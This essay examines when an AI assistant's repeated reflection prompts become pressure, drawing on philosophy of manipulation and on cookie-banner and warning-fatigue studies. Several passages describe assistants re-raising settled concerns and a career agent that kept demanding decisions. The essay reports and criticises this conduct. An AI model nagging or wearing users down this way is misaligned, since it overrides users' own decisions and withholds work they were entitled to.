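# When repeated reflection prompts from a conversational AI become pressure

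## What reflection prompts are and what repeating them does

A reflection prompt is a request to reconsider a choice before acting on it. People get them from websites, phones, doctors, relatives and conversational assistants, which are AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer in ordinary language. A single prompt takes a few seconds of a person's time. But if it keeps coming back after the person has answered, then after enough repeats it wears them down instead of helping them decide.

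Suppose a user asks an assistant to help draft a resignation letter, and the assistant asks whether they have another source of income. The user replies that they have decided. The assistant then asks again in slightly different words, this time whether the user has worked out how they will pay the rent. Quitting is legal and the user's own business, though it may well be a mistake. Few people would object to the question about income, but the question about rent is harder to defend.

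### Messages that look alike

Asking first for the user's last working day would have been a clarifying question, because the assistant needs the answer to write the letter. Even clarifying questions inconvenience the user, and the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells the assistant to weigh that inconvenience against the harm a wrong assumption could do (OpenAI, 2025). For trivial questions, it suggests stating an assumption that the user can correct. Here, the assistant could write the letter with two weeks' notice, mention that it had done so, and let the user change it. *Claude's Constitution*, from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, similarly lists needless check-ins and clarifying questions on simple tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026).

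The letter is the same whether or not the user has another income. The assistant asks about it for the user's sake, and the question implies that leaving a job with nothing lined up is risky, which makes it a reflection prompt. Some designers would rule out even one such prompt. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes a conversational agent for people facing big decisions. Its baseline version is instructed to ask one short, neutral, non-leading question per turn, without introducing a new viewpoint or going over what the user has already said. Those rules would allow "What matters most to you about leaving?" but arguably not "Do you have another income?"

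Now suppose the user never reacts to the income question, and instead pastes in their manager's name and asks for a warmer tone. They may have read the question and ignored it, or they may have skimmed past it. Asking once more can therefore bring the question to their attention if they missed it the first time.

In the example, though, the user did reply, so the question about rent is re-raising, which means voicing a concern again after the person has answered it. The reply also makes the resignation a settled choice, meaning one the person has stated after hearing and understanding the concern. Understanding can be hard to judge. "I've decided" doesn't show whether the user has another income, but any employee would understand the worry without an explanation, so the short answer is enough. The same answer would be less convincing if the concern were technical. For example, the user's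 contract might require staff who leave before March to repay a training grant, while the assistant has warned only about "contract terms". A user who then says "I've decided" may not know what they would owe.

A material change is a new fact, or a change in the plan, that gives the person a reason to reconsider. If the user later uploads the contract and the assistant finds the repayment clause, that clause is a material change, but the rent is not, because it was there all along. A prompt that reports a material change is not re-raising, even if it is the third message about money.

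Repeated prompts can also press undecided people to make a choice, whereas the assistant with the letter presses someone to undo a choice already made. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, analysed the conversations of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that led young adults through four days of reflection about their careers. The agent was scripted to get a decision at each stage. In the larger of the two studies, participants answered 1,145 of these demands, and about 15 percent of the answers were not decisions. One participant, asked to choose between seeking advice and applying widely, wanted to combine the two. When an answer was not a decision, the agent almost always asked again.

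### Why ask at all

An assistant asked for a resignation letter could simply write it. *Reflection Before Action* (2025) coined the term "pre-decision reflection" for the thinking that people do before a major decision. It also criticizes existing language models for often steering users toward solutions, which leaves people less aware of how they are deciding. Another risk is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with the user against its own assessment. For example, an assistant is being sycophantic if it calls resigning this week a brave step when everything the user has written suggests it is a bad idea. OpenAI wants its models to behave like a firm sounding board instead.

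The deeper case for asking people to reflect comes from philosophical work on self-government. The best-known account goes back to a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their will. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as to quit a job or to keep drawing a salary. People also form desires about their desires, which Frankfurt, in a passage on a Pomona College course page, calls "desires of the second order". *Frankfurt’s Compatibilism*, a teaching handout by Sider, defines the will as the desire that actually produces action, and a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be one's will. Frankfurt used the term "wanton" for a creature that has no such volitions and does not care which desire moves it.

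The user with the letter may have several first-order desires at once, such as to leave a job that bores them and to hurt a manager who embarrassed them in yesterday's meeting. On Frankfurt's account, the resignation is fully the user's own act if the desire that moves them is one they want to be moved by. A user who quits out of spite meets this condition if they are glad to act on spite, but not if they wish it had less of a hold on them. Reflective endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of the desire they act on, and a reflection prompt gives them a chance to find out whether they approve.

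A reflection prompt can therefore succeed without changing the user's decision. If a user who plans to resign stops, thinks about the rent and still wants to leave, the prompt has fully succeeded. The number of resignations withdrawn doesn't measure how well such prompts work.

The same idea runs through the companies' own documents. Askell and colleagues accept a user's reliance on Claude when it is reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. They also write that when someone decides on a risky personal venture, Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision belongs to that person. One question about income satisfies both halves of that advice; it is less clear that the question about rent does. OpenAI's 2025 text has a comparable example, in which a user asks whether to break up with a partner. The approved reply leaves the decision with the user and invites them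 to think back to when their feelings began to change. (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update to the Model Spec in August 2026, which deals with teenagers, false premises and the limits of the models' abilities, among other matters.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) groups Frankfurt's view with others it calls "coherentist". On these views, a person governs her own action when her motive fits her point of view on that action. Some coherentists find that point of view in her long-term plans. This matters for the letter, because a user who has saved for a year in order to leave endorsed the choice long before the conversation, and the assistant sees only the last step. A strictly coherentist view also counts an addict with no objection to the addiction as self-governing, however ill-informed that attitude may be. Reasons-responsive accounts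 therefore require a person's motives to be sensitive to the reasons that actually exist. Other accounts emphasize reasoning, and often require that the person can change her mind when she discovers good reason to.

All of these accounts can allow a single prompt, but they differ on whether a further message can help. If the user's endorsement is enough, a user who has thought about the choice and said so has already met the requirement, and asking again adds nothing. If contact with the real reasons matters, another message could still help a user who endorsed the choice because of a false belief, such as that a partner's salary covers the mortgage. But the message would help by correcting that belief, which "are you sure?" does not do.

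Frankfurt's theory faced a similar problem. If a desire needs approval from a higher desire, the higher desire seems to need approval too, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first replied by appealing to a person's "decisive commitments", and later to "satisfaction" with one's motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance. Both replies let reflection stop before it reaches certainty, whereas an assistant that asks "are you sure?", hears yes, and asks again provides no such stopping point.

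The assistant can stop raising its concern at that point without being sycophantic. It can write the letter without taking the concern back, and would be sycophantic only if it told the user, against its own assessment, that the plan was sound.

### What asking again can do to a person

At best, repeating a prompt may help a user notice something they missed the first time. For example, a user who skimmed the income question might read it properly the next time and realise they had forgotten a bill due in April. Repetition can't help in this way if the user already took in the earlier message.

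Users can also pay less attention to a prompt when it is repeated, an example of habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. If the assistant ends every draft of the letter with a line about income, the user may be skipping that line by the fourth draft. A user who has learned to skip the assistant's last paragraph will also skip the one that mentions the repayment clause. Consent fatigue is a similar effect, in which people pay less attention to requests for permission as the number of requests grows.

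Repeated prompts can also cause reactance, the resistance people feel when they think their freedom to choose is under threat. A user reacting this way still reads every word. They may have had doubts about resigning, and might have shared them if asked only once. By the third question, they are defending the resignation more strongly than they believe in it, and the prompt has made them less likely to reconsider.

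Attrition means getting someone to agree because they want the asking to end, not because a reason persuaded them. For example, if a user types "fine, I'll wait a month" but their view of the job, the rent and the manager hasn't changed, it is hard to call their agreement reflective endorsement.

Nagging means repeating a request that the person has already declined or ignored, whatever the effect. The effect can change with each repetition, as when a user overlooks one question, snaps at the next and gives in to the one after that.

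A researcher who records only whether users comply cannot tell some of these outcomes apart. A user who writes "all right, I'll wait" may have noticed something they had missed, or may be tired of the subject. A user who keeps refusing may have stopped reading the prompts, or may be reading them closely and getting angry. Asking users for their reasons helps, because someone who took in something new can usually name it. Checking again a week later, after the prompts have stopped, also helps.

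### What is particular to a conversational assistant

A form can also contain reflection prompts. In the career trial, some participants answered nearly the same questions in a plain survey. The survey accepted vague answers and went to the next question, while the agent waited and followed up. Nepal and colleagues also point to decades of experiments in which people treated machines with conversational cues as if they were people, being polite to them and trying to make a good impression. They argue that declining to answer such a machine feels like declining a person.

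An assistant can also keep rewording the same concern. A dialog box shows the same text every time, so its users learn to recognise it. The assistant with the letter can ask about income, then rent, then what the user's partner thinks, then how a gap will look to the next employer. Each looks like a new question but raises the same concern, so the repeats are hard to count for the user and for anyone who later checks the transcript. A participant in the career trial complained that the bot would sometimes "just rephrase their questions".

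A colleague who brought up the rent four times would lose an afternoon and perhaps a friendship. The assistant risks neither and does not get tired. It may also repeat itself by accident. If the user returns the next day in a new conversation and the assistant has no record of the old one, it will ask about income without knowing that the user has already heard the concern twice. Stored memory can prevent this. In the career trial, the agent opened three quarters of its later sessions by recapping the participant's previous decision. But an assistant could also use that memory to bring up a settled matter again.

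A company writes general instructions and the model composes each reply, so a designer may not know how often the assistant repeats itself. In the career trial, the agent kept to some rules that a person could check by counting, such as a two-sentence cap, which 72 percent of its replies met. It followed rules about manner much less often. It was told to ask gently challenging questions but challenged participants in only 1.2 percent of its turns. The trial used a single model as deployed in 2025, and later ones may do better, but a designer who tells an assistant not to nag should probably still read the transcripts.

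Those instructions reach many people. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message, since a decision about how to respond works more like a policy than an individual choice. Of 1,000 people who ask for a resignation letter, some have never thought about how they will pay rent and others have already made a budget. A single question about income gives those who have planned only one more line to read. Always asking again after "I've decided" pressures everyone who had already thought it through, for the sake of however many had not.

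The assistant can put its question below a finished draft, where the user is free to ignore it, or withhold the draft until the user answers. *Reflective Computing* (2026), a review that scores systems on seven dimensions of support for reflection, found that AI systems that slow people down usually impose the pause. All twelve AI systems it covers scored zero on inviting reflection, though they were tools for decision-making and writing, not tools built for reflection. A user who only wants a letter can give up on the assistant and write it alone, but this is harder when the assistant also runs the user's email and will be the one to send it. Some confirmation is appropriate before sending. OpenAI's 2025 text has the assistant spell out what it will send and to whom when it seeks confirmation for an irreversible step. Asking "Shall I send this to your manager now?" checks an instruction,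 whereas asking "Are you sure you want to leave?" at the same moment reopens the decision and delays the letter until the user answers.

Because an assistant won't stop asking out of fatigue or embarrassment, its designers have to set a limit. Under a stopping rule, the assistant may not raise a concern again after a certain point, for instance once the user has made a settled choice. A waiting period is a looser limit that requires a minimum time after a refusal before the assistant may make the same request again. With a one-month waiting period, the assistant in the example would write the letter now, and could ask about income again only if the user came back a month later, still employed, for another draft.

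## Philosophical accounts of pressure by persistence

Over lunch on Monday, Nora tells her friend Owen that she is leaving her job at the end of the month. Owen thinks she is making a mistake and asks what she will live on. She says that she has enough savings for five months and has made up her mind. On Tuesday he asks how she will pay the rent if finding work takes longer than five months, and she says she would move in with her sister. On Wednesday he asks about the rent again, and Nora says she has already answered. When he brings it up again on Thursday, she says, "Fine, I'll stay until the summer." She hasn't changed her mind about the job, the savings or the rent, and says this only because she wants to eat her lunch in peace.

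Owen has not threatened Nora or lied to her. His worry is sincere, the risk is real, and she could have kept saying no. Even so, by Thursday she seems to have a complaint against him that she did not have on Monday. Philosophers disagree about what it is. Some focus on what his repeated asking does to Nora, and others on what it implies about her.

### The price of saying no

Owen is nagging, and philosophers who write about manipulation usually count nagging as a form of it. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists ten tactics that someone might try after honest reasons have failed, including continual nagging, guilt trips and threats to sulk. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) has a case close to Nora's, in which an adult sulks and his friend gives him what he wants. The friend already knew he was upset, so learns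 nothing from the sulking, just as Nora learns nothing from Thursday's question.

Nagging is a problem for some theories of manipulation. One influential theory defines manipulation as hidden influence, but a parent whose teenager nags for a phone knows exactly what the teenager wants. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, raises a similar objection to the theory that manipulation always involves deception, because nagging deceives nobody.

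Some philosophers treat certain kinds of manipulation as pressure. They place manipulation on a scale between rational persuasion, which involves no pressure, and coercion, and say it works by adding a downside to refusal. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early example in a 1986 book on informed consent. A doctor makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient, still unconvinced, takes it because refusing would be awkward.

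Refusing burdens Nora with another lunch about the rent. On Tuesday she has no reason to expect one, so she can answer freely. By Thursday she has learned that every "no" brings another question. The burden comes from the pattern of questions, so somebody who read only Thursday's question would find nothing wrong with it.

Michael Kligman and Charles Culver wrote in 1992, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that influence becomes manipulative when its main aim shifts from convincing the other person in good faith to getting their assent by pressure. On Tuesday Owen may well hope to show Nora something she has missed. By Thursday he has heard her answer and has nothing to add, so it is hard to see what he could hope for except that she will tire.

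For Noggle, whether pressure on Nora is manipulative depends on her state of mind. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, or against their own better judgment, like a dieter who eats cake after deciding not to. A trick gives its victim a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, while pressure gets its victim to act against a judgment they still hold. Both are mistakes, and on Noggle's Mistake Account, influence is manipulative because it induces a mistake. Noggle's 2025 book, *Manipulation*, again includes nagging among the everyday forms of manipulation.

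Nora still judges on Thursday that leaving is best. If she agrees to stay because, in that moment, she gives too much weight to the relief of ending the conversation, she has acted akratically and Owen has manipulated her. Each repeat makes this more likely because she has less patience left. The philosopher Michael Cholbi has linked manipulation to ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use, so that a worn-down person forms intentions that don't reflect their considered values. The laboratory evidence for ego depletion is disputed, but the argument depends only on the everyday observation that tired people agree to things they would otherwise refuse.

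But Nora may have given in sensibly. Suppose she thinks a few more months in a dull job would be easier to bear than a few more weeks of Owen's persistence. She then acts on her better judgment and makes no mistake, so it is not clear how Noggle could call this manipulation. He could say that Owen has only bargained hard, but a friend who won't stop until he gets his way still seems to have done something wrong. In his encyclopedia entry, Noggle leaves open whether people will find the claim about akrasia convincing. He also reports a second doubt, that "mistake" may be too mild a word for something people often experience as a violation. Nora would probably complain first that Owen wouldn't leave her alone, and only second that he had led her into an error.

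### Trying too hard to influence people

Marcia Baron's *Manipulativeness* (2003) starts from the character of the person asking. Baron uses Aristotle's model, in which a virtue is a mean between two vices. Manipulativeness is the vice of excess in trying to influence others. The excess can lie in how far someone goes, their methods, their timing, whom they choose or what they want. The opposite vice is doing too little to influence others, as when someone keeps helpful advice to themselves or lets a drunk guest drive home without saying anything. Some of the manipulation Baron discusses is best understood as pressure rather than trickery, as is wearing a friend down over four lunches.

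On this account, proportion separates persuading from pressing. By asking his question on Monday, Owen avoids the vice of saying nothing. A fourth attempt would not be excessive if Nora were drunk and holding her car keys, but she is leaving a job with five months' savings and a sister to stay with. Wednesday's question already looks excessive, and Thursday's certainly does. Baron's model can't specify how many attempts are acceptable, because the right number varies with the stakes and the people. Anyone turning the model into an instruction for an assistant would have to fill in those details.

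Noggle doubts that excess alone makes persuasion manipulative. He imagines a case much like Owen's on Wednesday, in which someone keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide and has made it clear that the arguments are unwelcome. Noggle writes that this goes too far but does not seem to be manipulation.

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) concludes that someone can manipulate another person while offering only good reasons or sound arguments. In one of his cases, Jacques believes that life would not be worth living if there were no God, and his cousin James, who stands to inherit, presents him with the most powerful arguments for atheism. James relies on Jacques's reasoning and does nothing to impair it. If Gorin is right, Owen may be manipulating Nora even if what he says about the rent is true. If he keeps returning to the rent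 because that subject tires her most, he is using a good reason as what the philosopher Claudia Mills calls a "causal lever".

These tests depend on what the asker is trying to do, which makes them hard to apply to a conversational assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different notifications and keeps those that increase a target behaviour. It could end up with tactics that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. Two philosophers in the entry don't require a deliberate plan for manipulation. Baron argued in a later paper that a manipulator needs only to aim at getting their way and be reckless about the means, and may be unaware of having that aim. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as negligent influence, in which the influencer disregards whether their method shows the other person any reasons. A company that tells its assistant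 to protect users from bad decisions, but never checks how often it repeats its questions, could be negligent in roughly this sense.

### When a good reason is an insult

So far Nora's complaint has depended mostly on her giving in or being worn down, but she might have a complaint even if neither happened. In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, Tsai (2014) argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic, even though paternalism usually means overriding a person's choice for their own good, and a person who hears a reason remains free to reject it. Tsai sets three conditions: the speaker offers the reasons out of distrust in the other person's agency, meaning their ability to run their own life; the offer conveys that distrust; and it intrudes on decisions that are the other person's to make.

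The third condition is easily met throughout, because the job is Nora's business. The first two are not met on Monday, when Owen doesn't know about the savings and is partly asking to find out. Tuesday is borderline, because people do underestimate how long it takes to find work, and Owen could ask about that without thinking Nora careless. On Wednesday he asks a question she has already answered, so he must doubt either the answer or the thought behind it, and she can tell. Thursday's question repeats the insult without adding much to it. The pattern is different under the pressure accounts, because the burden of refusing grows with each question and may be small until Thursday.

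Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning it interferes with a person's inquiry for the sake of their own understanding. This describes a reflection prompt well. It also suggests why Nora can welcome a question on Monday but find it irritating on Wednesday, when she has finished her inquiry and Owen is trying to reopen it.

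*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, accepts that rational persuasion can be disrespectful but argues that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. This changes the verdict on some of the lunches, because how much Owen trusts Nora no longer matters. His question on Thursday would be fine if she had asked him to keep testing her plan, and Tuesday's would already be wrong if she had asked him on Monday to drop the subject. This rule is also easier for an assistant to follow than Tsai's, since a user can say "please stop asking", whereas distrust has to be inferred.

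Laskowski and Silver (2020), in *Wronging by Requesting*, make the related argument that a request can wrong a friend by expressing distrust. In their example, Stefan and Eva are old friends who always take turns buying drinks at a bar. Stefan buys the first round and then asks Eva to buy the next. Eva already knows that she has decisive reason to buy it, and Stefan knows that she knows, so his request expresses doubt that she will act on that reason. Doubting a close friend in this way is a failure of trust, which is disrespectful, and so the request wrongs her. Laskowski and Silver think this is true even if Eva has forgotten her round on dozens of Saturdays. Stefan should still give her the chance to do the right thing unprompted. They take no position on how many chances he owes her, and suspect that the answer is vague.

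The argument works only if Nora knows the reason and Owen knows that she knows it. He can't be sure of this on Monday, but he can by Wednesday, because she told him about her sister on Tuesday. Her case differs from Eva's in one respect: Stefan and Eva agree about what Eva should do, and he doubts only that she will do it. Nora doesn't accept that the rent is a decisive reason to stay, so Owen is doubting her judgment rather than her follow-through, and many people would find that harder to forgive.

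Laskowski and Silver's duty of trust also concerns close relationships. A user does not have that kind of relationship with an assistant, and may not care whether software trusts them. They may care somewhat, since Nepal and colleagues cite experiments in which people treated conversational machines like people. Tsai's three conditions do not include closeness, so they apply more directly to an assistant.

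Another of Laskowski and Silver's cases suggests a way to speak up without asking. Aoife has helped to pay for her son's wedding, and asks the couple to play traditional Irish music at the reception. She could instead have told them that she loves the music and left the choice to them. Owen could likewise say, "I'm still worried about the rent," and then drop the subject. This works once, but if he says it every day, Nora will hear a request even though he phrases it as a statement.

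### Whether the "yes" is Nora's own

Frankfurt asked whether a person wants to be moved by the desire they act on. On Thursday Nora wants to leave her job, but she also wants Owen to stop, and she acts on the second desire. If she wishes she hadn't, because she would rather be someone who stands by her decisions, then she does not reflectively endorse her "yes".

She may decide on reflection that giving in was worth it for the sake of peace, and Frankfurt's theory would then count giving in as her own act. But she would be endorsing her decision to give in, not staying in the job. If Owen had spent the week urging her to leave sooner, the same fatigue would have led her to say, "Fine, I'll go tomorrow." Since her answer would have followed his wishes either way, it shows nothing about what she thinks of the job. Agreement by attrition is therefore not endorsement of the thing agreed to, even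 if the person doesn't regret agreeing.

Frankfurt's theory concerns Nora's desires as they stand on Thursday. The philosopher John Christman also considers their history. On his test, a desire is a person's own only if, looking back, they would not reject the way they came to have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2025), citing Christman's work from 1991 among others, adds that the endorsement must not come about under conditions that effectively prevent reflection.

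Suppose that by the following week Nora does want to stay. This could have happened in either of two ways, and Owen may have asked the same number of questions in both. In the first, Tuesday's question made her ring her sister, and she learned that the spare room had been rented out. Nora looks back on this and is grateful. In the second, she said yes to get some quiet, told her manager, and then grew used to the idea. If she looks back on that and thinks "I only want this because he wouldn't stop", she rejects the history, and the desire fails Christman's test.

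Christman's test can catch attrition that a person later resents, but it may miss attrition that the person has come to accept. People who give in often find reasons for it afterwards, and if Nora has talked herself into staying, she may no longer object to how that decision came about. The condition about reflection won't always help, because a few irritating lunches don't prevent a person from reflecting.

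Sarah Buss, another philosopher, rejects the autonomy-based approach altogether. She argues that manipulation does not take away the victim's choice and generally relies on the victim making one. Nora did choose. Noggle's encyclopedia entry suggests the reply that pressure can compromise autonomy without amounting to coercion. Which of them is right depends partly on how much "autonomy" is supposed to cover, but Nora doesn't need to settle that to object that Owen ignored what she told him.

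### The case for asking again

There is a serious case for Owen's persistence. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026), a dissertation about changing people's minds on moral matters, starts from the premise that engaging others in persuasion is an essential way of recognizing their rational agency. If this is right and extends to choices about jobs, Owen respects Nora by arguing with her, because he treats her as someone who can weigh a reason and change her mind. A friend who drops the subject when she says "I've decided" avoids an argument, but may leave her alone with a mistake that he could see and she couldn't.

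People also say "I've decided" when they haven't quite decided, for instance because they are embarrassed to seem unsure. And a person can know something without having it in mind. Laskowski and Silver, who defend the view that requests work as evidence of reasons that already exist, note that a request can make someone attend to a known reason more closely, or attend to it again. Nora surely knows that her rent is due every month, but she might not be thinking about it in a week when she is furious with her manager. Three annoying lunches would be worth it if they kept her from being evicted.

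Most of this supports Tuesday's question but gives much less support to Wednesday's. Someone who recognizes Nora as able to weigh reasons should also recognize when she has weighed one, and her answer about her sister is good evidence that she has. If Owen thinks the rent has slipped her mind, he should be able to point to evidence, such as her signing a new lease. Otherwise the appeal to attention would justify asking every day forever, since anyone's attention might lapse at any time.

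Owen can also drop the subject without abandoning Nora. He can tell her once that he thinks she is making a mistake, and that he will gladly go over the numbers whenever she likes. She then knows his view and can come back to him. After a week of questions she is less likely to, because raising any doubt of her own would prompt more of them.

The argument from stakes is harder to answer. When someone is about to drive drunk, it hardly matters whether they hand over the keys out of conviction or exhaustion, as long as they hand them over. A doctor who asks a second time after a patient refuses treatment can make the same argument. But it is strong only when the harm is grave and close, and a single "yes" is enough to prevent it. Neither is true in Nora's case. She can still resign next month, and she probably will if only the lunches persuaded her to stay.

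### Where the accounts agree and disagree

All the accounts that find fault with persistence find some in the original story. The decision is Nora's, and she has answered in a way that shows she understood the worry. Owen points to no material change, knows that she doesn't want to discuss it, and carries on until she agrees, against her own judgment, to make him stop. If any one of these details were missing, the accounts would start to disagree about whether there was a fault. Even as the story stands, the philosophers would describe the fault differently. Noggle might call it manipulation only because Nora acts against her judgment, whereas Tsai would call it paternalism whether she did or not.

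If Nora holds out on Thursday and leaves her job as planned, Owen has induced no mistake and her choice is still her own. On the Mistake Account, he has at most tried to manipulate her. For Tsai, and for Laskowski and Silver, he still insulted her on Wednesday.

The accounts also differ on cases where persistence protects an earlier decision. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping her resolution. Noggle finds it plausible that Irving's action is not wrong on balance, though it would have been better to help her without manipulation. If Tonya is later glad of what he did, her desire to stay away passes Christman's test. The view that persuasion is wrong when it goes against a person's will gives no clear answer, since Tonya's will is divided between the resolution and the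 temptation. Most of the difficulty would disappear if she had asked Irving beforehand to keep pressing her.

Philosophers also disagree about how the relationship between the two parties matters. Patricia Greenspan doubts that manipulation always interferes with freedom more than people normally interfere with one another's, and suggests that when it is wrong, that is because it violates the terms of a particular relationship. Nora might put up with four questions about the rent from her mother but object to a second one from her bank. For Laskowski and Silver, closeness makes such pressure more objectionable, because the people closest to her owe her the most trust. An assistant that Nora began using last week has no history with her to set the terms, so they would have to come from what she has asked it to do and what its maker has told her to expect.

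## Cookie banners, consent fatigue and waiting periods after a refusal

A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device. Some cookies keep items in a shopping basket as the visitor moves between pages. Others let advertising companies recognise the same person on thousands of sites and build a profile of what they read and buy. European law allows a site to use the first kind without consent but requires consent for the second. Most sites ask for it with a cookie banner, a box that covers part of the page until the visitor clicks something.

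Most site owners would welcome a quick yes, but lawmakers wanted people to think before answering. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Bećirović, Dao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Senseful Consense* that it also requires "clear and plain language". Someone who consents in this sense has read the question, understood it and decided.

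Cunche, Le Métayer and Morel (2018), in *A Generic Information and Consent Framework for the IoT (Extended Version)*, quote guidelines in which the EU's data protection authorities warned of "click fatigue", or consent fatigue. When people face several consent requests every day, the requests become less effective as warnings and eventually "are no longer read". The authorities left it to companies to find a remedy, although a company that wants people to accept has little reason to look for one.

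### Why people stopped reading

A woman who reads her local newspaper online every weekday might not want advertisers to track her, so she refuses when the site asks for her consent on Monday. The newspaper has asked once, which is fair. But she also looks up a train, a recipe and a rash that morning, and each of those sites asks too, because under the GDPR each "controller" (an organisation that decides how to use personal data) needs its own consent. She has now answered the same question four times in one morning, although no site has asked her more than once.

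Accepting cookies is usually easier than refusing them. Bećirović and colleagues cite a study of the 500 most popular German websites, in which 86 percent of the banners with a "reject" option used visual cues to steer people towards accepting. On other sites, visitors have to open a settings panel to refuse.

On Tuesday the newspaper's site shows her the cookie banner again. A site can avoid repeating the question only by storing a record of the answer, and many sites don't store refusals. Secure Privacy, a company that sells consent software, wrote that most current banners reappear on every visit or after a short interval. The company has an interest in making new rules look like a big change, but its description will be familiar to people who regularly refuse cookies.

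A site that stores only acceptances keeps showing the banner until the visitor accepts. Suppose the newspaper's reader has a 5 percent chance of accepting on each visit, because she is in a hurry or hits the wrong button. The chance that she still hasn't accepted after 20 visits, or about a month of weekdays, is 0.95 to the power 20, which is about 36 percent. So out of 100 readers like her, about 64 will have given their "consent", although each of them would refuse 19 times out of 20. Real people are more consistent than this, since someone who has refused ten times will probably refuse again, but repeating the request after a refusal can still only add acceptances.

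Some of those clicks are mistakes, and others come from readers who are worn down and accept to make the banner go away. The newspaper can't tell from its records which are which.

People who care most about privacy may see the most banners. Many of them delete their cookies every week, including the one that records their refusal, so the banner appears again on their next visit.

### Studies that compare banners

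Most researchers who study cookie banners compare designs. In 2019, Christine Utz and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, varying the notice's position, choices and wording. Visitors were more likely to respond to a notice in the lower left of the screen. They were more likely to accept tracking when offered a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately.

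In a smaller field experiment with 40 participants, published in 2020, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points when the first screen had no option to refuse everything. Moving a button is unlikely to have changed that many people's minds about tracking, so many of the clicks were probably made without much thought.

Neither experiment tested whether people answer the fiftieth banner differently from the first. Nor did two large audits from 2026, which examined websites rather than people. In *When the Abyss Looks Back*, Singh, Jin and Kim (2026) checked 14,000 websites and found that many obstructed people who tried to withdraw their consent. Some set cookies even after an explicit refusal, so a visitor could refuse every day and still be tracked.

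Guo and Wei (2026), in *The Privacy Placebo*, measured how much effort a visitor to each of 500 websites must make before an alternative to "accept" is in reach. Their index is

PSI = α(D/vh) + βT + γF + δH

where D/vh is the distance scrolled, counted in screens, and T is the delay in seconds. F counts the times that keyboard navigation goes round in a circle, and H counts the hidden controls that the visitor has to uncover. The Greek letters are weights, which an auditor can set to 1. If a visitor must scroll half a screen, wait three seconds and open one hidden panel, the site scores 0.5 + 3 + 0 + 1 = 4.5.

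The index describes a single encounter with a banner. A site that asks once and a site that asks on each of 50 visits would both score 4.5, although visitors to the second have to make that effort 50 times. To measure the total burden of refusing, researchers would have to record how often the banner returns and multiply the score by the number of requests.

Bećirović and colleagues report a 2023 measurement by an analytics firm in which 68 percent of visitors ignored or closed the cookie banner, 25.4 percent accepted everything, 5.3 percent rejected everything and 0.4 percent opened the detailed settings. By contrast, in a 2024 Bitkom Research survey of about 1,000 internet users, 33 percent said they customise their choices. The two groups were different, but people probably also remember being more careful than they were.

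### Studies that measure repetition

A field experiment that Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell published in 2010, years before the GDPR, is more relevant to repetition. They showed different versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, who presumably cared about privacy more than most people. Users were less likely to consent when the wording was polite or the buttons stressed a free choice, and more likely when the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the long text that many programs show before installation. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of such agreements had trained users to click "accept" on anything similar. They inferred this without counting how many agreements each person had seen, but it would explain why a dialog that made the choice clearer got fewer acceptances.

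Fatigue can also lead people to give up. Hanbyul Choi and colleagues surveyed 324 internet users in 2018 about "privacy fatigue", meaning exhaustion and cynicism about protecting one's own data. Fatigue was more strongly linked to people's privacy behaviour than concern about privacy was. If that is right, a worried person may still click "accept" because she thinks refusing makes no difference. But the survey was taken at one moment, so it can't show that repeated requests caused the fatigue.

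The best evidence on repetition comes from security warnings, the messages a computer shows before a risky step. In a study published in 2015, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues showed people warnings several times while scanning their brains. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling after that. This is habituation, in which the brain responds less to a picture it has already seen. Resentment of banners or distrust of a company can't explain the drop, because the experiment involved neither.

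A single session in a scanner differs from ordinary life, so Vance, Anderson and colleagues followed people for longer in a 2018 paper. In one experiment, they combined brain scans with eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined over the week but partly recovered between days. In a separate field experiment, people installed apps on their own phones for three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. By the end, they heeded the warnings much less. Doctors who see frequent medication alerts show a similar decline.

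The researchers also tested "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time. These held people's attention better in the scanner, and in the field experiment adherence fell more slowly. That extra attention is useful when a warning is about a new risk, such as a phone's warning about a different app from the day before, because the warning contains new information.

An assistant that rewords a concern with each message is in effect sending polymorphic warnings, which users are less likely to skip. A user who has already decided therefore has to deal with the same concern again each time. Rewording protects against habituation, but it can also wear the user down more than repeating the same words would.

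### How long a "no" lasts

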